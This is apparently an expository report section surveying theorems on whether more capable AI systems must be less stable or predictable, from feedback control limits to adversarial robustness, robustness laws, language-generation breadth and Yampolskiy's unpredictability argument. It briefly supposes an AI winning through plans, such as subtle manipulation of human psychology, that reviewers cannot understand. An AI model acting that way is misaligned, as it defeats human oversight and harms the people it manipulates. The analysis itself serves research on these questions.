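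1. The response z₁ depends on the first error, which is d₀ + z₀. The response z₂ depends on the first two errors, and so on. Every z_k is therefore a function of the earlier disturbances and z₀.
2. Someone who knew those values could calculate z_k exactly. For that person, the error is the current disturbance plus a known number. Adding a known number moves a distribution without widening or narrowing it, so the error is exactly as uncertain as the disturbance.
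3. A person who does not know the past is at least as uncertain about the error as one who does. The entropy of e_k is therefore at least h(d_k | d₀, …, d_(k−1)).
4. Among all distributions with a given root-mean-square size, the Gaussian has the most entropy. An error with a certain entropy must therefore be at least as large as a Gaussian error with that entropy, which gives the formula.

None of these steps depends on how the controller calculates its response. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, and Fang and Zhu point out that the bound holds whichever function they approximate. An error that exactly meets the bound must be Gaussian. It must also carry no information about earlier disturbances, because the controller has already used all the information available from the past.

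### A worked example

Suppose each disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as might be the case for a gradually changing wind. Without control, the root-mean-square error is 1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.29. Someone who knows the past disturbances is uncertain only about the fresh noise, whose entropy is log₂√(2πe), or about 2.05 bits, so the floor on this error is exactly 1. For any Gaussian disturbance, the floor is the standard deviation of the part that can't be predicted from earlier disturbances.

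A simple controller reaches this floor, and a large neural network could not do better. After each step, the controller works out what the disturbance was and subtracts 0.9 times that amount from the next one, which leaves only the new noise.

The waterbed effect still applies. The controller's sensitivity is |1 − 0.9e^(−jω)|, with ω in radians per step. It ranges from 0.1 for the slowest disturbances to 1.9 for the fastest, and its logarithm averages zero over all frequencies. The controller reduces the total error because most of this disturbance's power is at low frequencies.

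Delay raises the minimum error. If each correction takes effect one step later, the controller has to forecast two steps ahead, and it can't correct for the noise that arrives during those steps. The minimum is then √(1 + 0.81), or about 1.35.

Fang and Zhu also give a version of the theorem for the largest possible error, which matters more for safety. Here the theorem gives a lower bound of about 2.07. The bound is valid but of little use in this case, because Gaussian noise has no maximum and so the worst-case error is unlimited whatever the controller does.

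We can also describe this example in terms of V and Q. Suppose a step succeeds if the error stays within some tolerance, and an observer who has seen every earlier disturbance forecasts whether each step will succeed.

| Tolerance | V without control | Q without control | V with the best control | Q with the best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.163 | 0.68 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.134 | 0.95 | 0.043 |

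Control improves V in both rows, but it makes Q worse at a tolerance of 1 and better at a tolerance of 2. Greater capability can therefore improve or worsen Q, depending on how much error the task allows.

With the best control, however, Q is always at its upper limit, V × (1 − V). The observer can state the overall failure rate but cannot tell which steps will fail, because any usable warning would have let the controller correct the error. An observer could do better only with information that the controller lacks. Without control, the errors are larger but partly predictable, because a strong wind at one step is usually followed by a strong wind at the next.

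### Unstable plants need information

Instability raises the floor on error. In discrete time, an unstable pole has a magnitude above 1, and a small deviation grows by that factor at each step. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, prove that for an unstable linear plant the floor is multiplied by the product of the magnitudes of all the unstable poles. The error here is the plant's total input, which is the controller's action plus the disturbance.

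If a plant has one pole at 2 and its disturbances are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, any controller that keeps it stable must allow a total input with a standard deviation of at least 2. A linear controller that halves the plant's deviation at each step achieves this minimum, so again a more sophisticated controller can't do better by this measure.

A controller for an unstable plant also needs a minimum supply of information. With a pole at 2, uncertainty about the plant's state doubles at every step. One bit of information can halve it, so the controller needs at least one bit per step. For several unstable poles, the minimum in bits per step is

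R = the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable poles.

This result, the data-rate theorem, originally concerned a perfect measurement sent over a limited communication channel. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend it to imperfect sensors. They count only the new information each measurement gives about the unstable part of the state, and prove that this must average at least R, even if the sensor is nonlinear and its noise is not Gaussian. Exceeding R is not always enough. Their guarantee of success requires some regularity conditions, and can require a higher rate when the remaining uncertainty is not Gaussian.

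The minimum rate is often small. The X-29's unstable pole of 6 rad/s requires at least 6/ln 2, or about 8.7, bits per second. Its flight computer corrected the control surfaces up to 40 times a second, and at that rate it needed only about 0.22 bits of useful information per correction. The aircraft was hard to control because its actuators and other hardware lagged, which extra information would not have fixed. Like the floor on error, the required rate depends on the plant and not on the controller's sophistication.

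### Which AI systems meet the assumptions

A robot that balances or steers is the clearest case because it acts, measures the result and acts again while wind, friction and uneven ground disturb it. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) takes a related approach that does not require an error signal. It derives an upper bound on the average reward any control policy can achieve with a given sensor, whether engineers wrote the policy by hand or trained a neural network. In this report's terms, the bound is a limit on capability, and better sensing can raise it.

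A software agent can also meet the assumptions of Fang and Zhu's theorem if it repeatedly adjusts something measurable. An agent that reorders stock for a warehouse is an example, with customer demand as the disturbance and the gap between actual and target stock as the error. Two complications can arise:

- The agent may have information from outside the loop, such as a weather forecast that helps it predict demand. The calculation then has to include that information, and the floor falls. A more capable agent might find more such sources.
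- The agent may influence the disturbance. If it also sets prices, demand depends partly on its own decisions, so the floor is no longer a fixed property of the market.

The limits of feedback fit most work that people give to language models less well. A coding agent that runs tests, reads the failures and revises its program works in a feedback loop, but a program's correctness is not a distance from a target that disturbances and corrections simply add to. A language model writing an answer also takes each word it has produced as input, but it usually has no measured error to reduce. Theorems about such systems would need a different definition of error.

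A classifier that labels a single image has no feedback loop because its answer does not affect its next input. Bode's theorem therefore does not apply to it, and any tradeoff between its accuracy and its stability needs a separate proof.

Where the floor applies, it comes from the unpredictability of the world and the instability of the system being controlled. A more capable controller can get closer to the floor but does not raise it.

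### Control theory applied to language models

Several works from 2025 and 2026 apply ideas from control theory to language models, but few prove limits. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research (work on making AI systems follow human intentions) needs formal control theory, and sorts possible controls into ten layers, from computer hardware to social institutions. As a position paper, it is better evidence that alignment research lacks this theory than that a limit exists.

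*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety to people who supervise AI agents in companies. The law holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the framework, human variety multiplied by the gain from tools such as automated triage must be at least as large as the agents' variety. Using this inequality to rule out a particular arrangement would require measuring both kinds of variety on the same scale.

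*Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) carries the data-rate theorem over to agents that exchange messages. It proposes that useful information must arrive at least as fast as uncertainty grows, but describes this condition as "a conjectural template, not a theorem".

Delay is a more promising connection between the limits of feedback and learned systems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats an agent as a feedback loop in which the harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and memory, supplies the feedback. The paper argues that a better model may make fewer mistakes, but the harness determines how many steps pass between detecting a mistake and correcting it. This is a reason to study the model and harness together, but it doesn't prove that any limit exists.

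*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds "rising intelligence alongside falling guarantees". Guarantees are weakest when a model sends actions directly to a machine, and stronger when it writes code that engineers can check before running. According to the survey, hardly anyone has analyzed whether a system stays stable when a language model switches it between modes. Missing guarantees are a practical problem, but they do not show that stability is impossible or that it becomes harder to achieve as models improve.

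#### Proofs of stability

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do prove something about agents that change a controller while it is running. Their condition for stability is

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ + (ln ν_σ)/τ_σ + (ln ν_c)/τ_c.

Here γ is the rate at which deviations die away if the agent changes nothing. Each term on the right is the destabilizing effect of something the agent does: adjusting the controller's parameters, revising its goals, taking time to reason or call tools, switching between controllers, and rearranging its own workflow. For example, switching too often between two individually stable controllers can make the system unstable. In a small simulation without delay or adaptation, the theory required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system remained stable down to about 1.2 seconds.

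This "stability budget" is a sufficient condition for stability, whereas Bode's fixed total, which it resembles, is a limit on every controller. An agent that exceeds the budget may still be stable, as the simulation shows. The budget covers how fast and how often an agent makes changes, not how well it does its task. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for a language model, and they leave out misunderstandings of language altogether.

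*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) builds a feedback loop around a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining it over many steps. The controller compares the probability of a chosen answer with a target and adjusts how strongly it pushes on the model's internal activations. If the push is proportional only to the current error, some error always remains, because zero error would mean no push. Adding a term for the accumulated error removes this remaining error, and the paper proves that the loop is then stable for a range of settings.

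The proof uses a linear approximation around one operating point for a single prompt. Under that approximation, a version of Bode's theorem should apply, so the controller would amplify some fluctuations in the probability. But the approximation fails once the model has settled on an answer, so the amplification could matter for only a few steps.

#### Limits on memory, training and communication

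Another use of the theory gives limits that apply directly to language-model agents. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) studies agents that must decide from a long log of grants and withdrawals whether a service currently has access to a database. It calculates that a memory needs 110 to 281 bits to hold the current permissions. That would fit in 7 to 17 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the smallest memory tested has 64 tokens, so this limit never constrains the agents in the experiments.

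A second theorem has more practical force. Suppose a memory selects log entries without regard to their order. It keeps b entries, and m entries concern the permission in question. For pairs of histories that differ only in the order of the last two such entries, the average error rate is at least

1/2 − b/(m − 1).

When the memory keeps 4 entries and 33 are relevant, any model that reads it will be wrong at least 37.5% of the time, however capable the model is. If the memory instead keeps the last entry that took effect for each part of the permission state, a model that applies the rules correctly will make no errors.

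No theorem in the paper limits a model that reads the entire log in order, and in that setting the more capable model stayed accurate on longer logs. The 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on approvals and on refusals) of 0.83 with 8 events, but only 0.48, about chance, with 256. The larger reasoning model gpt-oss-120b still scored 0.95 with 256 events and 0.87 with 1,024. If capability traded off against reliability, we would expect the opposite.

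*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on training that involves no feedback loop. It derives the largest average gain in reward possible when a model's output probabilities stay within a given distance of the original model's. A larger gain may therefore require a larger departure from the original. This would be a tradeoff with predictability only if staying close to the original model made the new model's failures easier to forecast, which the theorem does not cover.

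One proposed limit does grow with capability. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) models a human and an AI as agents that can each distinguish a limited number of kinds of situation. If the AI distinguishes N_A kinds and the human N_H, aligning them takes at least log₂ N_A − log₂ N_H bits of communication. With 1,024 kinds for the AI and 16 for the human, the minimum is 6 bits, and it rises by one bit each time the AI's number doubles.

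The paper proves this bound within its model, but presents its application to human oversight of AI as an interpretation. The bound also concerns communication rather than prediction. A supervisor who only needs to know whether an action will be safe may not need all the distinctions the AI makes, so the amount of communication required could rise while Q stayed the same or fell.

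## Proofs about accuracy and stability in classifiers and text generators

Researchers have proved other limits for classifiers that label one image at a time, which the theorems on feedback do not cover, and for text generators, which those theorems fit poorly. On some data, any highly accurate classifier must be easy to fool with small changes to its input, though on other data a classifier can be perfectly accurate and impossible to fool in this way. For text generators, avoiding invalid text can conflict with being able to produce all valid text.

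### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing the correct answer, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For instance, a person still sees a dog in an altered photograph, but the classifier labels it a cat. "Slightly" is hard to define, so researchers usually allow any change up to a fixed size ε. For images, ε is often the most that any one pixel value may change, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

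Standard accuracy, which is V for ordinary inputs, is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every permitted change, so it can never exceed standard accuracy. It measures stability under small input changes, which is only one kind of predictability, and it can differ sharply from Q. If an attack always succeeds, robust accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows which inputs the attacker altered can predict every error.

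### A task where high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to work it out from two kinds of evidence:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Suppose p = 0.95.
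- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

With η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

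An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak features misleading. For an input labeled +1, lowering each weak feature by 0.06 moves that feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the label −1, and their average gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

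The theorem says that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

against an attacker who can change each feature by 2η or more. For p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier that is 96% accurate can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one that is 99% accurate can have at most 19%. The 99% case shows why:

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of inputs, so it must label at least four fifths of that 5% correctly. On those inputs it follows the weak features against the strong one.
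2. The attacker reverses the weak features on every input. On the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right, the two kinds of evidence now disagree, just as they did in step 1.
3. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart from those in step 1, so it again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. This is now a mistake. It is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

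On the remaining 5% of inputs, all the evidence now points to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right only by misclassifying a larger number of ordinary inputs.

This theorem comes close to a real analogue of the waterbed effect. It is an inequality with stated assumptions, and it holds for every classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. But it limits robust accuracy, not Q, and it depends on the strong assumption that an attacker can fake the most accurate evidence in the data.

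### Natural error and boundary error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) separate two reasons why a classifier fails under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary, where its answer switches from one label to another.

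Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%, which makes it less accurate than the first classifier but more robust.

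The equation alone does not imply a tradeoff, because it allows both errors to be zero. Bode's integral fixes the total that a designer must distribute, but here the total can change. Whether both errors can be zero depends on the data. They cannot both be zero in the striped example, because the correct label changes within the distance an attacker can move an input.

### Separated classes allow both

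The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if different classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data there is always a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of size r.

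The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a dog by less than r. The original picture is a dog, so the altered one is less than r from the nearest dog. The original was at least 2r from every cat, so the altered one is still more than r from the nearest cat. The classifier therefore still labels it a dog.

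Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four standard image collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The last column compares the changes the theorem tolerates with those researchers usually test.

| Image collection | Usual attack size (ε) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes (2r) | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
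| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four collections.

The theorems of Tsipras and Yang can both be true because they make different assumptions about the data. In Tsipras's task, the noise in the weak features has no upper limit and the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label, so the same input can occur with either label. Yang's theorem does not apply because it requires a gap between the classes, and here there is none.

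Yang and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the tradeoff is not inherent in image classification. But the measurements come from finite samples, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. In Tsipras's task with 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels will typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, and the attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.06. A sample from that task would easily pass the separation test, even though the tradeoff holds there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples don't guarantee perfect results on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets, but close pairs are extremely rare in Tsipras's task too.

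Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible for images, because people recognize objects despite changes too small to notice. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, accuracy and robustness may conflict only over the last few points of accuracy.

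### From existence to learning

Yang's classifier needs the distance to every possible member of each class, but a learning algorithm has only a sample. Training may therefore not find a robust and accurate classifier even if one exists. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Yang's main comparison withstood attacks on about 91% of its training images but only 49% of its test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

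Robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning. The literature review in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites a 2018 result for a simple task with two Gaussian classes, where the number of examples needed increases by a factor that grows as √d, with d the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a similar rule for photographs would mean roughly 55 times as many examples. Robustness can also require more computation. Yang and colleagues cite a task for which finding a robust and accurate classifier is computationally much harder than finding an accurate one.

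Someone with enough data and computing power could have both accuracy and robustness, so needing more of these resources isn't itself a tradeoff between the two. But a builder with a fixed budget may still have to give up some accuracy to gain robustness, or the reverse.

### Larger models can be smoother

Stability can also require a larger model, meaning one with more parameters (the values that training adjusts). In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness" about how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy data closely. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small constant is stable because a small change to its input can change its output only slightly.

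Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates the law as follows. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, apart from constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

ε√(nd/p),

where ε now stands for how far the model's error falls below the noise level. Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

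The reasoning has three steps:

1. A smooth function of many random inputs barely varies. With d inputs and a Lipschitz constant of L, its typical fluctuation is about L/√d.
2. To fit the noise in n labels, the function's small fluctuations must happen to line up with that noise. For any one function chosen in advance, the probability of this is roughly e^(−ndε²/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably from each other. For one of them to succeed, p must be at least about ndε²/L², which rearranges to the law.

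The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 examples with 3,072 values each. For a dataset of that size, the factor √(nd/p) is about 55 with 50,000 parameters, 5.5 with 5 million, and 1 with about 154 million. These numbers illustrate how the limit scales and are not a guide to how many parameters to use. The constant in Peter's version is only 1/512, and Peter did not try to optimize it.

This law does not support the idea that more capable models must be less stable. If capability comes from adding parameters, the model can also be more stable. If it comes from adding data without parameters, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant rises, and if both grow in proportion, the limit stays the same. The law also contains no term for accuracy on new inputs. It applies to models that memorize noise in their training labels, and a model can be capable without doing that.

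#### How general the law is

Several results extend the law. Peter proves it for models with many outputs and for examples that depend on one another, such as successive states of a random process. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, in which high stability again requires about nd parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes, in its review of related theory, an extension to the error measures commonly used to train classifiers.

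The law depends on two important assumptions. The first is isoperimetry, the property of the data used in step 1. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops this assumption, but its results are weaker. As Peter summarizes them, one bound is proportional to √(n/p), without the factor of d, and another grows only as n^(1/d). For 50,000 examples with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so that bound hardly constrains anything. The claim that smooth fitting takes d times as many parameters therefore depends on the data being spread out in many dimensions.

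The second assumption is that the parameters are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks that violate the law when there is no limit on the size of their parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that, up to one logarithmic factor, the law holds for two-layer networks with a common type of activation function, however large their parameters are.

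Having enough parameters also does not guarantee stability. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simple types of model. One became robust once it had about nd parameters, but the other remained fragile at any size. Size makes stability possible, but a model's design and training determine whether it is stable.

### Generating valid text without knowing the language

A text generator has many correct outputs to choose from, so it can avoid errors by producing only the safest ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this as a game. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce one of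 its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the chosen language and is one the adversary has not yet revealed.

The generator gets no feedback and never sees an invalid string, but it has unlimited computing power. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the language from valid examples alone is impossible for most interesting lists.

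Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, give an example with numbers instead of words. The candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upward. Someone who has seen 5, 3 and 9 can't tell whether the language starts at 3 or −10, or has no lower limit. But 10 and all larger integers are valid in every case.

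A generator that has stopped making errors has V = 1 and Q = 0, so perfect validity and perfect predictability are achievable together in this model. However, when the list is infinite, the theorem puts no bound on when the last error occurs, and the generator receives no signal that its errors have ended. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is enough to end the errors.

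The generator may lose breadth. In the example with integers, it never produces a number smaller than those it has seen. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, point out that a generator of English could avoid errors forever by repeatedly adding "very" to the same short sentence. This is not a failure under V, but most users would consider it one, because they expect a chatbot to answer questions on more than one subject.

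### Why full coverage brings errors

A generator has full breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string that it has not yet seen. The integers also show why this can conflict with validity. Suppose a generator always ended up with full breadth and no errors. An adversary could defeat it like this:

1. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the language started at 0. Eventually the generator must rule out every negative number, because these would be errors.
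2. The adversary reveals −1 and continues upward, as if the language started there. Eventually the generator must allow −1 but rule out everything below it.
3. The adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on forever.

Every integer eventually appears, so the language is the set of all integers. But the generator repeatedly excludes infinitely many valid integers, so it never permanently achieves full breadth.

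Kalavasis and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). If no algorithm can identify the languages on a list from valid examples, then no generator of a broad type can combine full breadth with validity. The type includes any program that writes one token at a time, as language models do. The result holds whether the examples come at random or from an adversary. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* then removed the restriction on the type of generator and proved that full breadth without errors is possible exactly when identification is.

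This result implies that, on such a list, no predictor that learns only from valid examples can always end up forecasting a broad generator's errors perfectly. Suppose a generator covers the whole language but makes some errors, and a predictor with the same examples could eventually tell exactly which of its outputs are invalid. Discarding those outputs would leave a generator with full breadth and no errors, which the theorem rules out.

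This link between breadth and predictability holds for every design, but it does not put a lower limit on Q. One misjudged string among infinitely many satisfies the theorem, so the average forecasting error could still be close to zero. The theorem no longer applies if the generator learns from invalid examples as well as valid ones. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that full breadth without errors is then possible for every countable list. They take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, which marks some outputs as wrong.

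#### Generators that keep changing

Approximate breadth allows a generator to miss a finite number of valid strings. It is slightly easier to achieve than full breadth, but only for generators that are allowed to keep changing which strings they can produce.

Suppose the language is either all the positive integers or all of them except one. The adversary withholds 7 until the generator drops it from its set of possible outputs, then reveals 7 and withholds another number that is still in the set. If this continues forever, the generator never stops changing the set, although at any time the set may be missing only a few numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a generator must eventually stop changing its set of possible outputs, approximate breadth is exactly as hard to achieve as full breadth.

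Here one form of predictability does involve a tradeoff. On some lists, a generator can be valid and almost completely broad, or it can settle on a fixed set of outputs, but it cannot always do both. The theorem concerns whether the set keeps changing as examples arrive, so it does not apply to a deployed model that has stopped learning, or limit how well anyone could forecast such a model's errors.

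### How much a valid generator can cover

Full and approximate breadth are demanding standards. A generator that covers half of a language fails both, because it still misses infinitely many strings. Researchers later studied what fraction of a language a valid generator can cover.

If the strings have a fixed order, for example by importance, a natural measure is what share of the first n strings the generator produces as n grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm could have a share of zero. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) gave an algorithm whose share is always positive and, by Cai and colleagues' account, at least one eighth. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to one half, the best possible for a generator that makes no random choices.

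By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce the generator's breadth. The limit of one half arises because the adversary takes turns with the generator, and strings the adversary reveals first do not count toward the generator's share. The adversary can therefore claim half of the language's strings even if the generator knows the language. Cai and colleagues show that if the adversary has to fix its order in advance, a generator that makes random choices can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A generator that produces nine strings for each one revealed has a limit of 90%.

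But averages can hide local gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, describe a set of all the positive integers except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. It covers almost 100% of the first n integers when n is large, yet it has arbitrarily long gaps. In a language model, a gap like this might be an entire topic the model never writes about.

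Kleinberg and Wei measure the share of a language's strings that a generator produces in every large region of the language, instead of only from the start. For some lists of candidate languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors must produce almost none of the strings in some arbitrarily large regions. This tradeoff is a worst case. For other lists, including many infinite ones, such a generator can produce half of the strings in every large region.

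If each string is a point in two or more dimensions, there may also be no single best generator. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, construct a list of possible languages where better coverage of one forces worse coverage of another. No generator design can avoid this tradeoff, but every generator that balances the two as well as possible still eventually produces only valid strings, so the tradeoff does not reduce predictability.

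### Allowing some errors

Real language models keep making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies whether generators can achieve more breadth if they are allowed to get a fraction β of their outputs wrong indefinitely. Tolerating errors can help only with uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to write as a list, because for any countable collection a generator can already cover half the language without continuing to make errors.

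For every β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages that a generator can handle with an error rate of β but no lower. They also construct a collection for which a valid generator exists but can cover only a vanishing share of the language, and allowing errors at any rate does not improve coverage. There is therefore no general rule for how much breadth a generator gains when more errors are allowed.

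A theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarize, puts a number on the error rate of some language models. Under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data,

error rate ≥ R − M − 1/√n,

where R is the fraction of facts that appear only once in the training data, M is the model's miscalibration, and n is the number of training examples. If R is 10%, M is 2% and n is one million, the model must produce false statements at least 7.9% of the time.

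Rearranging the theorem shows that the error rate and the miscalibration must add up to at least R − 1/√n, so reducing one far enough forces the other to rise. This has the form of the waterbed effect. But M describes how well the probabilities that a model assigns to strings match how often those strings occur. It doesn't measure Q, because a forecaster of V needs to know how likely a particular answer is to be right. The limit also depends on how many facts are rare in the training data, not on how capable the model is, so training data that repeat more of the facts would lower it.

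## Arguments that a more capable system cannot be predicted

None of the theorems about feedback, classifiers or text generators implies that more capable systems must be harder to predict. Several writers have argued for this conclusion more directly, from what it means to be intelligent or from what computers can decide, but their arguments do not establish a tradeoff. In the most precise model of the problem, competence makes an agent easier to predict.

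### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, calls an AI system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even when they know its final goals. The paper argues that this must be true of a superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
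2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, nobody is that smart, so the supposition is false.

Arbital calls the underlying idea Vinge's Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

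Step 1 supposes that a person can predict every decision, so refuting it shows only that each person must fail to predict at least one. The proof still allows for someone who correctly predicts 999 out of every 1,000 decisions. Even a weak chess player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as those that escape an immediate threat of checkmate. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and the proof does not quantify how much better.

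Step 3 fails if the person has a copy of the system. Given the same inputs and random numbers, the copy makes the same decisions as the original, so the person can predict those decisions by running it, without becoming any smarter. The person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence, but this is consistent with the definition, which compares the superintelligence only with people. In practice, running the copy may take as much computing power as running the original, and the person has to know what inputs the original will receive. The copy also needs a safe place to run, and a system that can tell it is in a simulation may behave differently there.

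Arbital notes that the principle can break down in a simple, closed domain where people already know the best moves. For example, a superintelligence can't play tic-tac-toe better than a careful child.

People can also check many decisions that they could not have predicted. Finding the two prime factors of a large number may be beyond anyone, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is easy. The same goes for a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. If an AI system's decisions take effect only after someone approves them, the reviewer has to recognize a bad decision, not foresee it. This works only for decisions that people can evaluate. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's description of an agent that wins by means we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them". Reviewers might not understand a plan that depends on subtle effects on human psychology, for example.

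The proof also compares the system with a particular predictor, an unaided person, so it does not show that capability itself makes a system unpredictable. Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise from the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from an observer's forecasts for Deep Blue, is a counterexample. If those forecasts are well calibrated, the observer will find the two players' moves about equally surprising, although RandomBlue plays much worse chess.

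Yampolskiy reports the objection that even a world run by superintelligence would be partly predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects such a system to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and to arrange matter according to whatever values its creators gave it. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics rule out some futures. Nobody has been able to test these forecasts, and they concern broad outcomes, which the proof doesn't address.

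### Foreseeing success without foreseeing the moves

Predicting outcomes is often enough, because the quantity Q measures how well a predictor forecasts success, not individual actions. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what a weak player means by saying that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would forecast the same move for both of them in any position. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore means believing that the game will probably end in one of the many positions in which he has won.

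A perfect reasoner could work out the chance of a win from complete forecasts of how each game would unfold. People can't do that much calculation, so they estimate the chance from what they know about the player's goal and ability. Deep Blue plays the move its search rates highest, so if it makes an unexpected move, its search must have rated that move above the one the observer thought was best, and the move is probably good.

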